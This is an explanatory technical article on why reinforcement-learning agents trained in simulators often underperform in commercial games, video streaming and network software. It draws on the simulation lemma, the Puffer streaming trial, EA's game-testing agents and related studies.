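# Why reinforcement-learning agents that work in research simulators often fail in large commercial software

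## Reinforcement learning, research simulators and commercial software

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without needing to be shown the right move. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher later. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) traces the method's best-known results from Atari games played from the pixels on the screen, through Go and chess, to the real-time games StarCraft II and Dota 2. The last two are commercial games, but the agents that mastered them came from outside research laboratories and served as demonstrations, so no studio had to ship them, patch them or run them on a customer's console.

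Companies have been slow to adopt reinforcement learning in commercial software. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) attributes this to the gap between tidy experimental set-ups and the poorly defined systems that companies run. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl et al., 2025) reports that game studios had still rarely used it to create characters.

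### The learning loop

In a simple example, a game has two paddles and a ball, and a player scores by getting the ball past the other paddle. The agent, the program that observes and acts, controls the left paddle. At every frame it receives an observation of six numbers: the vertical position of each paddle, and the ball's position and speed in two directions. It then chooses one of three actions, up, down or stay. The game advances by one frame and returns a reward of +1 if the ball has just passed the opponent, −1 if it has passed the agent, and 0 otherwise. An observation, an action and its result make up one step, and the steps from a serve to the next point make up an episode.

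The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it could be a small neural network with six inputs and three outputs, which give the probability of each action. The network's internal numbers, called weights, are random at first, so the paddle moves erratically. During training the agent plays thousands of episodes, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make actions that tended to lead to points more likely.

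Rewards in this game are rare and come late. A good shot may not win the point until 50 frames later. Training therefore maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won 50 steps later counts for about 0.6 of an immediate point.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues use the standard formal model of this loop, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a reward function, the discount γ and a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that situation s′ follows when the agent takes action a in situation s. In the paddle game, the transition function describes the physics, such as the angle at which the ball bounces. The agent in this example only samples from that function, once per step, and never reads it directly. Training produces a policy that suits one particular transition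 function and one particular reward function, and the policy is not guaranteed to work with any others. Much of the trouble with commercial software arises because the product behaves differently from the training environment, its makers want something other than what the reward function measures, or the product yields too few samples to learn from.

Much research code wraps the environment (everything the agent acts on) in the interface described in *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software library. Its two central functions are `reset`, which puts the environment in a starting state, and `step`, which carries out one action. Only `step` moves the simulation forward, so in a game like tennis the ball stays still for as long as the agent needs to compute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which `step` returns the new observation, the reward, some extra information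 and two separate flags for the end of an episode. One flag marks termination, when the episode reaches a real end such as a scored point, and the other marks truncation, when a step limit cuts it off, perhaps in the middle of a long rally. The difference matters to the learning algorithm because further rewards would have followed a truncated rally, while none follow a finished one.

### The projects behind most of the evidence

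Three of the best-documented attempts to use this loop in commercial software come from the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA). *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained to fly helicopters in the shooter Battlefield 2042 and to drift through the zero-gravity passages of the horror game Dead Space. These agents test whether a player could reach every place in the game without getting stuck. In the second project, a learned policy decides where the goalkeeper stands in the football game EA SPORTS FC 25. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which trained foot soldiers in Battlefield 6 to move to a destination less stiffly than they do under the hand-written system.

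GT Sophy is a racing agent for Sony's Gran Turismo games. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes how it went from a research project in 2020 to a permanent opponent in Gran Turismo 7 in November 2023.

Puffer, a free research website at Stanford University, streams live television. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) used it to compare algorithms that choose the picture quality of the next few seconds of video, including one trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Puffer is not commercial, but its viewers and their internet connections are real.

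Web agents are a more loosely defined group of programs, usually built on a language model, that operate websites through a browser. They read a page as text or a screenshot, then click and type to do tasks such as booking a ticket.

### What a simulator gives for free

Researchers seldom list the conveniences of their environments because they are always there, but people who try to work without them notice at once. For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (2020), Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann interviewed seventeen people who create agents for commercial games. Many of the complaints from those using reinforcement learning concern something that a research simulator would have supplied.

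| | Research simulator | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thousands of steps per second | About 120 per second for EA's goalkeeper; five per second in one engineer's first experiment |
| Restarts | One command restores a starting state | Developers must build starting points themselves, and a live session has none |
| Fixed version | Any change in behaviour brings a new version number | A game in development can change every day |
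| Automatic score | Every step returns a reward | Somebody has to invent the reward |
| Harmless mistakes | A bad action costs a little computing time | After release, a bad action reaches a player, viewer or customer |

An agent gathers a million steps in a little over three minutes at 5,000 steps per second, in two hours and twenty minutes at 120, and in more than two days at five. The engineers whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed could not simply run the game faster, because they lacked the computing power and the game's physics degraded at higher speeds.

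Restarting a game for training requires choosing where to restart it. A full football match contains only a few moments from which a goalkeeper can learn much, so Sestini and colleagues worked with an expert to define practice scenarios, each with its own starting positions and opponents. To design the reward, they asked a professional goalkeeper how a real keeper would act in each scenario and turned the answers into a formula. Other aims are harder to express as a formula. One designer interviewed by Jacob and colleagues said the most important test of an agent was "Is it fun?", which game engines don't measure.

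The products in the right-hand column also differ greatly from one another. A game is itself a simulation. The studio owns the code, can run many copies, can switch off the graphics, and loses only time when an agent crashes a helicopter during training. The operator of a streaming service cannot copy the internet for training, and stalled videos affect real viewers even if the algorithm learns nothing from them. A web agent usually works on someone else's site, where mistaken purchases are not automatically undone. Games are therefore probably the easiest large commercial programs in which to train an agent, and other companies should expect more severe versions of the difficulties that studios report.

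### Three meanings of transfer

Transfer means keeping performance when something moves from one environment to another, but people use the word for three different kinds of move. Suppose the paddle agent plays perfectly and a studio wants the same success in a commercial tennis game.

The studio might keep the algorithm and its settings, discard the old weights and retrain from scratch in the tennis game. Algorithms have become fairly good at this. Luo and colleagues cite DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with one training configuration, although it learned a separate policy for each. On a smaller scale, Gillberg and colleagues found that the set-up they had developed for helicopters needed very little adjustment for Dead Space. When retraining fails, it is usually because the agent gets too little experience or the reward is hard to define. The tennis game may run too slowly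 or crash too often, or nobody may be able to write a formula for what a good opponent does.

Alternatively, the studio might move the finished policy into the tennis game and let it play without further learning. The product's speed then hardly matters during training, but every difference between the two games does: how the ball bounces, how long a key press takes to act, and whether the six numbers still mean the same thing. More practice in the old game does not remove these differences and may only fit the policy more closely to the wrong physics. Gillberg and colleagues kept the differences small by training on a flat, stripped-down test range that contained the same helicopter as the full game. The policy that Yan and colleagues tested on Puffer faced much larger differences, because it moved from replayed records of network speed to the live internet, and it did not outperform a simple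 hand-written rule.

Even an agent that was trained and installed successfully can become outdated when the product changes, because its weights stay the same. For example, an agent that plays a tennis game well may fail after the designers make the ball faster. Gillberg and colleagues consider it almost certain that a model trained early in a game's development will need retraining at some point. Even a small change can cause failure. Luo and colleagues point to experiments in which a policy could fail in an alternative mode of the same Atari game. The problem also occurs outside games. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of systems that interact with people, treats redesign and redeployment after significant changes as one of its two central challenges.

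Because these failures have different causes, a remedy for one may do nothing for another. An algorithm that learns from fewer steps makes retraining practical, but it does not correct a simulator's physics. Even a perfect simulator of this month's build does not protect a policy against changes in next month's. Luo and colleagues stress that showing a training procedure works in many games is different from showing that a single policy does, and that neither result shows a policy will still work after an update.

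### Nine challenges from 2019

An early attempt to write the whole problem down came from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, who worked at Google Research and DeepMind. They had in mind robots and cooling plants as well as software, and they named nine obstacles:

1. The agent has to learn from fixed logs that some earlier controller produced.
2. It has to learn on the real system, from few samples.
3. Observations and actions consist of many continuous quantities, like the sensors and valves of a data centre's cooling system.
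4. There are safety limits that the agent should never, or almost never, break.
5. The agent sees only part of the situation, so the system seems random or seems to drift, as when a pump wears out.
6. The reward is unclear, mixes several aims, or has to reflect the worst case and not just the average.
7. The people who run the system want to understand the policy and its actions.
8. Decisions must come at the system's own pace, which may mean within milliseconds.
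9. Actions, measurements or rewards arrive late, sometimes by weeks.

A year later, *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) announced a set of simulated tasks in which researchers can turn on eight of the nine challenges. The paper left out explainability, the seventh, as too abstract to define easily. Explainability can still determine whether a project succeeds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a budget hotel chain that got its system into use only by reducing the action to a single discount that its managers could interpret.

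The list has held up well, though it fits commercial programs imperfectly. It assumes that a good simulator rarely exists and that there is often only one copy of the real system, which is false for a game studio. It also has no entry for a program whose developers rewrite it while the agent is learning. The fifth point, on systems that drift, comes closest, but a new build can change a program more than wear changes a pump. In their 2026 paper, Sestini and colleagues drew up seven requirements from inside a studio, with a different emphasis. Two of them, short training time and a tight limit on computation at run time, resemble challenges on the 2019 list. The other five are that designers can control the behaviour, that the learned part fits into existing hand-written code, that the system stays maintainable, that developers can find and fix its bugs, and that characters seem authentic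 and not superhuman. Any team would make most of these demands of any component in a large program. An agent could meet all nine of the earlier challenges and still be unsuitable for a studio because nobody there can repair it.

### The kinds of evidence

Most knowledge of these problems comes from case reports, in which a company's staff describe a system they built. Examples include EA's papers and Sony's history of GT Sophy. They contain details that no outsider could supply, and EA's staff write frankly about what went wrong. But each covers only one or two products, and the people who built the system often judge the result themselves.

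Interviews cover more companies, but in less detail. Jacob and colleagues interviewed seventeen people from large studios, independent studios and industrial laboratories, whom they found through personal referrals. Only the six from laboratories worked mainly with machine learning, and their employers expected proofs of concept, not finished products. The study dates from 2020, so its figures describe the tools of that time.

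Controlled trials are rare. The clearest example of one is the Puffer trial, in which Yan and colleagues randomly assigned viewing sessions to algorithms, did not tell viewers which one they had, and streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. Even a year of viewing per algorithm would not have been enough to distinguish a 20 percent reduction in stalling from chance. A game studio that tries a new opponent on a few dozen playtesters can learn whether they like it, but has little chance of measuring a small effect.

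Nobody seems to have counted the projects that failed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* groups confirmed deployments by field but doesn't give the total number of attempts. Gillberg and colleagues found only a few published examples of reinforcement learning in game production, which could mean that few teams tried it or that many tried and gave up. Failures are published less often than successes, since a company has little reason to write up an agent that it dropped. No one can therefore say what percentage of these agents fail. The known obstacles also come mostly from teams that overcame them, so they may not include the ones that stopped other teams.

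## How a small error in a simulator becomes a large loss in the product

A policy trained in a simulator may run in the product for thousands of steps, and any difference between the two environments can affect it at every step. A theorem called the simulation lemma puts an upper limit on the resulting loss. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 while studying how agents should explore an unfamiliar environment.

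### The simulation lemma

The lemma compares the value of one fixed policy in the two environments, where value is the discounted sum of rewards that the policy collects on average from a given starting situation. Two numbers describe how far off the simulator is. The first, e_r, is the largest error in the reward over all situations and actions. The second, e_p, measures the error in what happens next. For a given situation and action, each environment has a probability for every possible next situation. The L1 distance between these two sets of probabilities is the sum of the absolute differences between them, and e_p is the largest such distance for any situation and action.

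In the paddle game from the previous section, suppose a ball hitting the paddle's edge flies upward with probability 0.500 in the simulator and 0.505 in the product, and otherwise flies downward. The L1 distance between the two distributions is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01, although only one such ball in 200 flies in a different direction in the product.

If every reward lies between 0 and R, the lemma takes the following form, as in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026):

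|V_simulator − V_product| ≤ e_r / (1 − γ) + γ · e_p · R / (2(1 − γ)²)

The lemma bounds the difference between the two values by a term for wrong rewards plus a term for wrong transitions, and the second term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the square to a short recursive argument. Let D be the largest possible difference in value. In one step, the reward can be off by e_r. The policy may also land in the wrong situation, with probability at most e_p/2, and lose at most everything it could still have earned. That loss is R/(1 − γ), multiplied by γ because it begins one step later. Even if the policy lands in the right situation, its value from there can be off by D, also multiplied by γ. So D is at most e_r + γe_pR/(2(1 − γ)) + γD. Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma. The transition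 term contains a square because it multiplies how much a wrong transition can lose by how many chances there are for one to occur, and each contributes a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, R = 1, e_r = 0 and e_p = 0.01, the simulator has perfect rewards and sends at most one step in 200 to the wrong state. A policy can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the lemma's bound on the difference is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, about half the maximum. An error of the same size in the reward does far less harm. With e_r = 0.01 and perfect transitions, the bound is 1.

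The figure of 49.5 overstates even the worst case, because the recursive argument counts a new error at every step, including steps after the two environments have already diverged. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two environments still share, which is at least (1 − e_p/2)^t after t steps. This gives an exact limit, 33.1 in the example, and they construct a pair of environments that reaches it.

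A similar case in a game would be a helicopter that earns one point for every step it can still move. It can always move in the simulator, but in the product one step in 200 snags it on scenery that the simulator lacks, and it earns nothing from then on. The simulator predicts 100 points, but the helicopter earns only 66.9 in the product.

The loss depends heavily on how far into the future rewards count. The next table uses the same error, e_p = 0.01, and changes only the discount factor.

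| γ | Highest possible value | Limit from the lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 (more than the highest possible value) | 833 |

The policy can lose about 4 percent of its value with the shortest horizon and more than 80 percent with the longest. A simulator that looks very accurate when a developer compares single steps with the product could therefore still predict a whole session poorly.

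Real losses are often smaller, because few failures in a product are as permanent as the helicopter's. A frozen video, for example, usually starts again. Nobody can measure e_p for the internet or for a game with thousands of moving objects, so the lemma cannot predict how well a particular policy will perform there. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) sorts the differences between simulation and reality into observations, actions, transitions and rewards. The lemma covers only transitions and rewards, and assumes that observations and actions are the same in both environments.

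### How training finds the errors

Because e_p is the largest error anywhere, one badly modelled part of a game can make the limit useless, even if the agent never goes there. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with an average, weighted by how often the policy visits each situation in the simulator, so errors in situations it never visits there do not raise the limit.

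That is reassuring for a fixed policy, but training keeps changing the policy and therefore the states it visits. An algorithm that maximizes simulated reward will favor actions whose value the simulator overestimates, just as it favors actions that are actually good.

Suppose the paddle agent can play a straight shot or a corner shot. The straight shot wins 60 percent of points in both the simulator and the product. The corner shot wins 50 percent in the product but 70 percent in the simulator, because the simulated ball sometimes slips through the opponent's paddle at steep angles. If the agent rarely plays corner shots at the start of training, the faulty physics hardly affects its average score. By the end of training, it plays almost nothing but corner shots, and its score has risen to about 70 percent in the simulator but fallen to about 50 percent in the product. If the simulator had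 underrated the corner shot instead, the agent would have learned to avoid it, and the studio would have lost a good shot without seeing a suspicious result.

Small random errors are enough to cause the same problem. If 1,000 policies are all worth exactly 50 points in the product, and a simulator misjudges each one independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, the policy that looks best in the simulator will appear to be worth about 66. Searching over more of these policies raises the best apparent score further, but the chosen policy is still worth 50.

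According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun, a policy that is optimal in the simulator can fall short of the best policy for the product by up to twice the error in value. This is because the simulator may overestimate the value of the policy that training picks and underestimate the value of the best one. In the earlier example, the limit rises from 33.1 points to 66.2. To guarantee a policy within two points of the best, a team would need a simulator that goes wrong no more than about once in 10,000 steps.

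### The Puffer trial

Streaming video is a good place to look for such losses because the task is simple and many people watch at once. A streaming service cuts each programme into chunks and stores every chunk in several versions. On Puffer, chunks are about two seconds long and come in ten versions, from roughly 200 to 5,500 kilobits per second. The player keeps up to 15 seconds of video in a buffer, and before each download an algorithm picks a version of the next chunk. If it picks large files and the connection slows down, the buffer empties and the picture freezes, but always picking small files gives viewers with good connections a needlessly poor picture.

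Simulators for this task usually replay traces, which are recordings of how a connection's speed changed over time, and calculate how long each chunk would have taken to arrive. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh used this method to train Pensieve, a policy they published in 2017. In their own evaluation, it beat earlier algorithms by 12 to 25 percent.

Yan and colleagues put Pensieve on Puffer alongside four other schemes:

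- BBA is a hand-written rule that looks at the buffer. The fuller the buffer, the larger the chunk it allows.
- MPC-HM estimates the connection's speed from the last five downloads and plans the next few chunks for the best mix of sharp pictures, steady quality and little stalling.
- RobustMPC-HM is a more cautious version of the same planner.
- Pensieve is a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, that picks the chunk directly.
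- Fugu, which Yan and colleagues designed themselves, keeps the planner from MPC-HM but uses a neural network to predict how long each chunk will take to arrive. The network learned by supervised learning, meaning from examples with known answers, in this case downloads that Puffer had recorded.

Viewers in this randomized trial never knew which scheme they were using. The main comparison ran for about eight months of 2019 and covers 637,189 streams, with 13.1 years of video. (The 38.6 years mentioned earlier are the site's total, including other experiments.) Picture quality here means SSIM, a standard measure of how closely the compressed picture matches the original.

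| Scheme, from least to most stalling | Picture quality in dB (higher is better) | Share of time stalled, in percent | Minutes on site, on average | Change in quality between chunks, in dB (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC-HM | 16.01 | 0.12 | 31.0 | 0.98 |
| Fugu | 16.64 | 0.13 | 33.6 | 0.74 |
| Pensieve | 16.26 | 0.17 | 31.6 | 1.05 |
| BBA | 16.56 | 0.19 | 32.1 | 1.11 |
| MPC-HM | 16.61 | 0.22 | 30.8 | 0.79 |

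Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA, but each stalling figure has a margin of error between 13 and 21 percent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Pensieve's picture quality was clearly worse. Fugu was the only scheme that did better than BBA on both stalling and picture quality. Its viewers also stayed 5 to 9 percent longer, though the whole difference came from sessions of more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues do not fully understand why.

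The comparison is not entirely fair to Pensieve. Its reward counts bits per second, while the other four schemes received the SSIM score of every available chunk and tried to maximize it. Measured in bits per second, Pensieve came second, behind BBA, so its poor results in the table are partly due to its different goal rather than a faulty simulator. But Yan and colleagues did ask Pensieve's developers for advice, trained six versions of the network as the developers suggested, and deployed the one that did best in manual tests.

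### What the replayed connections left out

Yan and colleagues also ran the same schemes in an emulator, where a real server and real browsers exchanged video over an artificial connection whose speed followed traces collected by the US Federal Communications Commission. In the emulator, Pensieve stalled least and MPC-HM had the best picture quality, and nearly every scheme offered a reasonable compromise between the two. The schemes ranked differently on the live site, so the emulator results would have misled a team using them to choose an algorithm.

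A small error in a simulator can become a large loss partly because stalling is rare and unevenly spread. Only 4 percent of the streams in the main comparison stalled. Connections slower than 6 megabits per second made up 14 percent of viewing time but 83 percent of the stalling. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed, because a few extreme cases account for much of the total. A collection of traces can match the typical connection well and still contain too few of the bad connections, where the algorithm's choices matter most.

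The emulator also did not match some typical conditions. Speeds in the commission's traces had a markedly different spread from those in Puffer's own sessions. Every chunk in the emulator had the same delay, while real delays vary and other traffic competes for the line. On a real connection, large and small chunks also achieve different speeds, so the agent's choice partly determines the speed it gets, whereas a replayed trace has the same speed whatever the agent does. In the lemma's terms, the transition probabilities are wrong in a way that depends on the action, so the agent can learn the wrong effects of its actions.

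To see how much the traces mattered, Yan and colleagues trained a new Pensieve on traces from Puffer itself and compared it with the old version for a month, over 3.8 years of video. The new version did better than the old one, but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Better traces removed some of the error, and the way the simulator replayed them may account for some of the rest. We can't tell from the trial whether Pensieve had learned to exploit particular mistakes in its simulator or had not been trained for the conditions it met.

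### The same failure without reinforcement learning

A method that doesn't use reinforcement learning can also fail when it is trained in a simulator. Yan and colleagues trained a second copy of Fugu in the emulator, with the same planner and a network that learned by ordinary supervised learning. Only the source of the examples was different. On the live site, over nearly a year of video, this copy did far worse than the normal Fugu and worse than every other scheme in the test.

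Supervised learning therefore does not protect against a bad simulator, but it can work without one. Fugu's network only has to predict how long a download will take, and the server measures the actual time within seconds, so every real download is a usable training example. Pensieve has to learn the consequences of a series of choices, including choices that nobody made in the recorded session, so it needs an environment that responds to those choices. In practice, that usually means a simulator.

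Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every night on the previous two weeks of data because they expected changes in the internet to make older training data less useful. They then compared the current version with versions from February, March, April and May 2019, in some cases 11 months after those versions were trained. Across 10.7 years' worth of video, they found no benefit from daily retraining.

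*On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) examined almost 900 days of the same comparison. Daily retraining had improved picture quality by 0.17 percent and reduced stalling by about 4 percent on average, but in some months the retrained version stalled half as much as the old one, and in others twice as much. The paper attributes this to choosing training examples at random, since most sessions are alike and a random sample contains few of the rare, difficult ones. The paper's own system, Memento, discards examples that resemble many others and keeps the unusual ones. Over nine months on Puffer, it retrained only seven times and stalled 14 percent less than the version that never changed. For this product, the variety of the training data mattered more than its age. However, Puffer's predictors all learned from the same site and the same kind of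 viewers, which is a more stable setting than a game whose designers change the physics.

### Why the agent can't simply learn from viewers

Training on the live service avoids the need for a simulator, but it requires a lot of data. Yan and colleagues estimate that it takes about two years' worth of streaming to reliably distinguish two schemes whose true performance differs by 15 percent. Their estimate seems plausible, because even with about 2.6 years of video for each scheme, they could not measure stalling to better than 13 percent.

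The heavy tail is again the cause. If 96 streams out of 100 never stall, one viewer with a terrible connection can outweigh all the good decisions an algorithm made for the others. Viewing times also vary widely. Two copies of the same algorithm will therefore show quite different averages until each has served a great many viewers.

This is a serious obstacle for reinforcement learning in particular, because the method works by varying an action slightly and measuring how the reward changes. Puffer had about 60 viewers at any moment, so collecting two years of streaming data took 12 days. That is enough data for one comparison between two finished schemes. Training requires evaluating an enormous number of small changes to a policy, most of which make much less than a 15 percent difference.

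A simulator avoids the noise by testing both schemes on exactly the same connection. But any mistake in the simulator affects all the results in the same way, and more simulated data does not average it out. Which problem is worse depends on the size of the service. Yan and colleagues mention that YouTube has more than 60 million streams running at once, which adds up to about two years of viewing every second.

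### Later trials at Facebook and on Puffer

*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a week-long test at Facebook of ABRL, a scheme similar to Pensieve, on more than 30 million viewing sessions. Compared with the existing hand-written algorithm, ABRL raised the average bitrate, the number of bits per second of video, by 1.6 percent and reduced stalling by 0.4 percent. On slow connections the gains were 5.9 and 2.4 percent.

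The increase in bitrate held on every day of the week. The change in stalling is less certain, and Yan and colleagues count it as statistical noise. Either way, the gains are a fraction of what Pensieve achieved in its developers' tests. Mao and colleagues point out that most of Facebook's web viewers used computers with good connections, which left any algorithm little to improve. They add that even a small reduction in stalling would save years of waiting every day across the platform.

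ABRL's simulator was better in at least one respect than the one used to train the Pensieve that first ran on Puffer, because its traces came from more than 100,000 sessions on Facebook's own service. Mao and colleagues also chose the reward by automatic search rather than fixing it in advance. The search tried different weights for bitrate and stalling, trained a policy with each and kept those that beat the existing algorithm on both measures in simulation. Viewers never used the resulting neural network, because the team replaced it with a linear formula that engineers could check. This increased stalling by 0.8 percent in simulation. They still report that the simulated buffer behaved differently from a real one, and list this as a problem to work on.

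*Plume* (2023) reports a more impressive result from Puffer itself. It presents a way of choosing which traces an agent trains on, instead of drawing them at random, and a streaming policy called Gelato that was trained this way. In a comparison between October 2022 and October 2023, covering 58.9 years of video, Gelato outperformed the leading alternatives. A version trained on randomly chosen traces did less well, so part of the improvement came from a better choice of traces, as with Memento. The result shows that reinforcement learning can work for streaming, despite Pensieve's failure in 2019.

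### One changed rule in a radio network

The Puffer results show that the emulator and the internet differ, but in so many ways at once that nobody can say how much each difference contributes. *RAN Simulator Is NOT What You Need* (Le and Nikaein, 2023) isolates a single error. It studies the radio network of a factory where driverless vehicles stream video to a central computer. The network's software divides transmission time into slots. Every 10 milliseconds, an agent for each vehicle requests one slot more, one fewer or the same number. The agent has to keep its vehicle's video fast and prompt within a budget of 260 slots per second.

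Le and Nikaein made a "simulator" by copying OpenAirInterface, which is real network software, and changing one rule. The rule determines how densely the software packs data into the radio signal. The original sets the density according to how many transmissions fail, while the altered copy follows settings from the official mobile-phone standard. Both are sensible ways to run a network. They trained one agent on the altered copy and another on the original, then tested both on the original.

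The agent trained on the altered copy met its targets less often, probably because the two rules put different amounts of data into a slot. An agent that had learned how many slots a video needs under one rule would request the wrong number under the other. Overall, training on the real software gave 16 percent better service than the alternatives in the test. It also made the service 19 percent more predictable, meaning that results in use were closer to results in training.

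Le and Nikaein conclude that one should not use such simulators at all, but one altered rule in a short demonstration is weak evidence for that. They were also presenting their own method of training on the real software, and the vehicles' data traffic and radio conditions were artificial throughout. Still, the experiment shows that a difference many engineers would regard as a configuration detail can noticeably reduce a policy's performance. Commercial programs contain thousands of such details, and a team that writes a simplified simulator has to guess which ones matter.

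### Copying a system or rehearsing a method

How much a simulator's errors matter depends on what a team uses it for. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) separates two uses that researchers often confuse. A "digital twin" is a close copy of one real system, and the team deploys the policy trained in it directly to that system. A "vibe simulator" captures only the general character of the system. The team uses it to test its whole procedure, from collecting data to evaluating the result, then discards the simulated policy and trains a new one on real data.

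Jiang noticed the confusion in a conversation about another wireless network. Jiang had suggested building a simulator first, and a collaborator objected that modelling how radio beams reflect off surfaces would itself be a huge research project. The collaborator was thinking of a digital twin, while Jiang wanted a crude simulator that would reveal mistakes in the method before they wasted weeks of work on the real network.

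The simulation lemma shows the risk of using a simulator as a digital twin, a stand-in for the real system. Pensieve's simulator was used this way, since the policy trained in it went directly to viewers, but a replayed trace is a rather rough copy of the internet. The same simulator might have been adequate for finding bugs in the training code. Most research simulators can only help a commercial product in that second way, because nobody built them to resemble the product.

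A rough simulator can get the physics wrong, but according to Jiang it must impose the same restrictions as the real training. If the team will have only fixed logs from the product, its agent should learn only from fixed logs in the simulator. Jiang applies this to a dispute over Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by repeatedly returning the game to situations it had already reached. Some researchers called this cheating. Jiang considers it legitimate if the final policy is trained in an accurate simulator, which can restart from any situation, but invalid as a test of a method that must later learn on a real system without that ability. A method that works in the simulator under the right restrictions may still fail on the real system, but one that fails in the simulator can be dropped before anyone spends months collecting data.

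## What the agent can see and do inside the program

The simulation lemma assumes that the agent has the same observations and actions in the simulator and the product. Research environments define both in advance, such as the six numbers and three moves in the paddle game. A football game draws a picture for a human player, keeps thousands of values in memory and takes button presses as input. Engineers have to decide which of these the agent receives and controls, and a bad choice can make an easy task impossible to learn.

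### Sources of observation

An agent in a game can receive the image rendered on the screen or the engine state, which consists of values the program stores, such as positions and speeds. It can also probe its surroundings with rays, straight lines that the engine extends from the character until they hit something, or read a small map of nearby obstacles. A web agent works from a screenshot or the page's underlying code.

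| Source | Main cost | What it misses | Product changes that can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered image | Drawing a picture for every agent, and a larger network to process it | Anything hidden or off screen | New textures, objects, lighting or visual effects |
| Engine state | Engineers' time to choose and connect each value | Anything the engineers left out | New mechanics, or a new meaning for an old value |
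| Rays | One query to the physics engine per ray | Objects between two rays | Obstacles too thin or too low for the rays to hit |
| Obstacle map | Building the map and looking up the part around the agent | Height and movement | Walls that collapse, or areas with several floors |
| Screenshot of a website | Many tokens, the units in which a language model processes text and images | Hidden settings and content further down the page | A new layout or theme, or a pop-up |
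| Page structure | Cleaning up long, cluttered code | The visual arrangement | Rewritten code, even if the page looks the same |

Engine state can also reveal too much. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, uses a search tool that can find iron ore 20 blocks underground, as Maniar and Banatt point out in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026). A test agent with such a tool could finish a quest that no human player could finish, because a human would never find the ore.

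### The Battlefield helicopter

Gillberg and colleagues decided against image input for their helicopters in Battlefield 2042. They trained 250 helicopters at once, and rendering a separate view for each would have taken far too much computing power. Image input also makes the policy sensitive to new textures, objects and visual effects, which artists keep changing until release. The network would have needed extra layers to process images, slowing training and decisions. Images would have ruled out using the test range, because a flat level without textures looks nothing like the finished game.

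The agent instead receives 24 numbers per step from the engine:

- the positions of the current and next waypoints, relative to the helicopter (six numbers)
- the distance to the current waypoint, and the distance from the straight line that leads to it from the previous one (two)
- the height above the ground (one)
- velocity and acceleration in three directions (six)
- the helicopter's rotation, and how it has changed since the last step (eight)
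- how directly the helicopter faces the waypoint (one)

The network receives the three latest observations together. Because the positions are relative, a waypoint 50 metres ahead looks the same anywhere on the map, so the agent does not have to learn each place separately. The observations do not include buildings or trees, so the agent depends on waypoints that lead around them.

These numbers stay the same when an artist repaints a hillside, but other changes can affect them. Gillberg and colleagues scale all distances to the size of the playable area. If designers enlarge that area and engineers adjust the scale to match, an input of 0.1 will represent a longer distance than it did in training.

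### Every reward needs an observation

The helicopter's reward at each step has four parts:

reward = a / (distance from the line) + b × (how directly it faces the waypoint) + c × (progress towards the waypoint) + d × (1 on arrival, otherwise 0)

The team can adjust the weights a, b, c and d. The agent also receives a penalty for flying on its side or upside down. Each part of the reward corresponds to something in the observation: the distance from the line, the facing direction, the distance to the waypoint (which covers both progress and arrival) and the rotation.

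Gillberg and colleagues recommend that an agent's observations always include what its rewards depend on, because otherwise the rewards look random to the agent and undo earlier learning. In their example, an agent penalized for hitting the ground needs an observation such as its height.

Suppose an agent flying a helicopter must decide whether to descend without a height reading. In nine cases out of ten, the helicopter is high up, and descending earns 1 point. In the tenth, it is just above the ground, and descending loses 20 points. All ten cases look identical to the agent, so it has to treat them alike. Descending earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points on average, while staying level earns 0. The agent will learn never to descend, so it will never land. With a height reading, it could descend only in the nine safe cases and earn 0.9 points on average.

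Gillberg and colleagues would rather have too many observations than too few. However, each observation takes time to collect, both in training and in the finished game, and irrelevant or misleading ones can make learning harder.

### Rays and obstacle maps

The foot soldiers in Battlefield 6 have to find their own way around obstacles, so they need more information about their surroundings than the helicopters do. Sestini and colleagues compared two ways of providing it.

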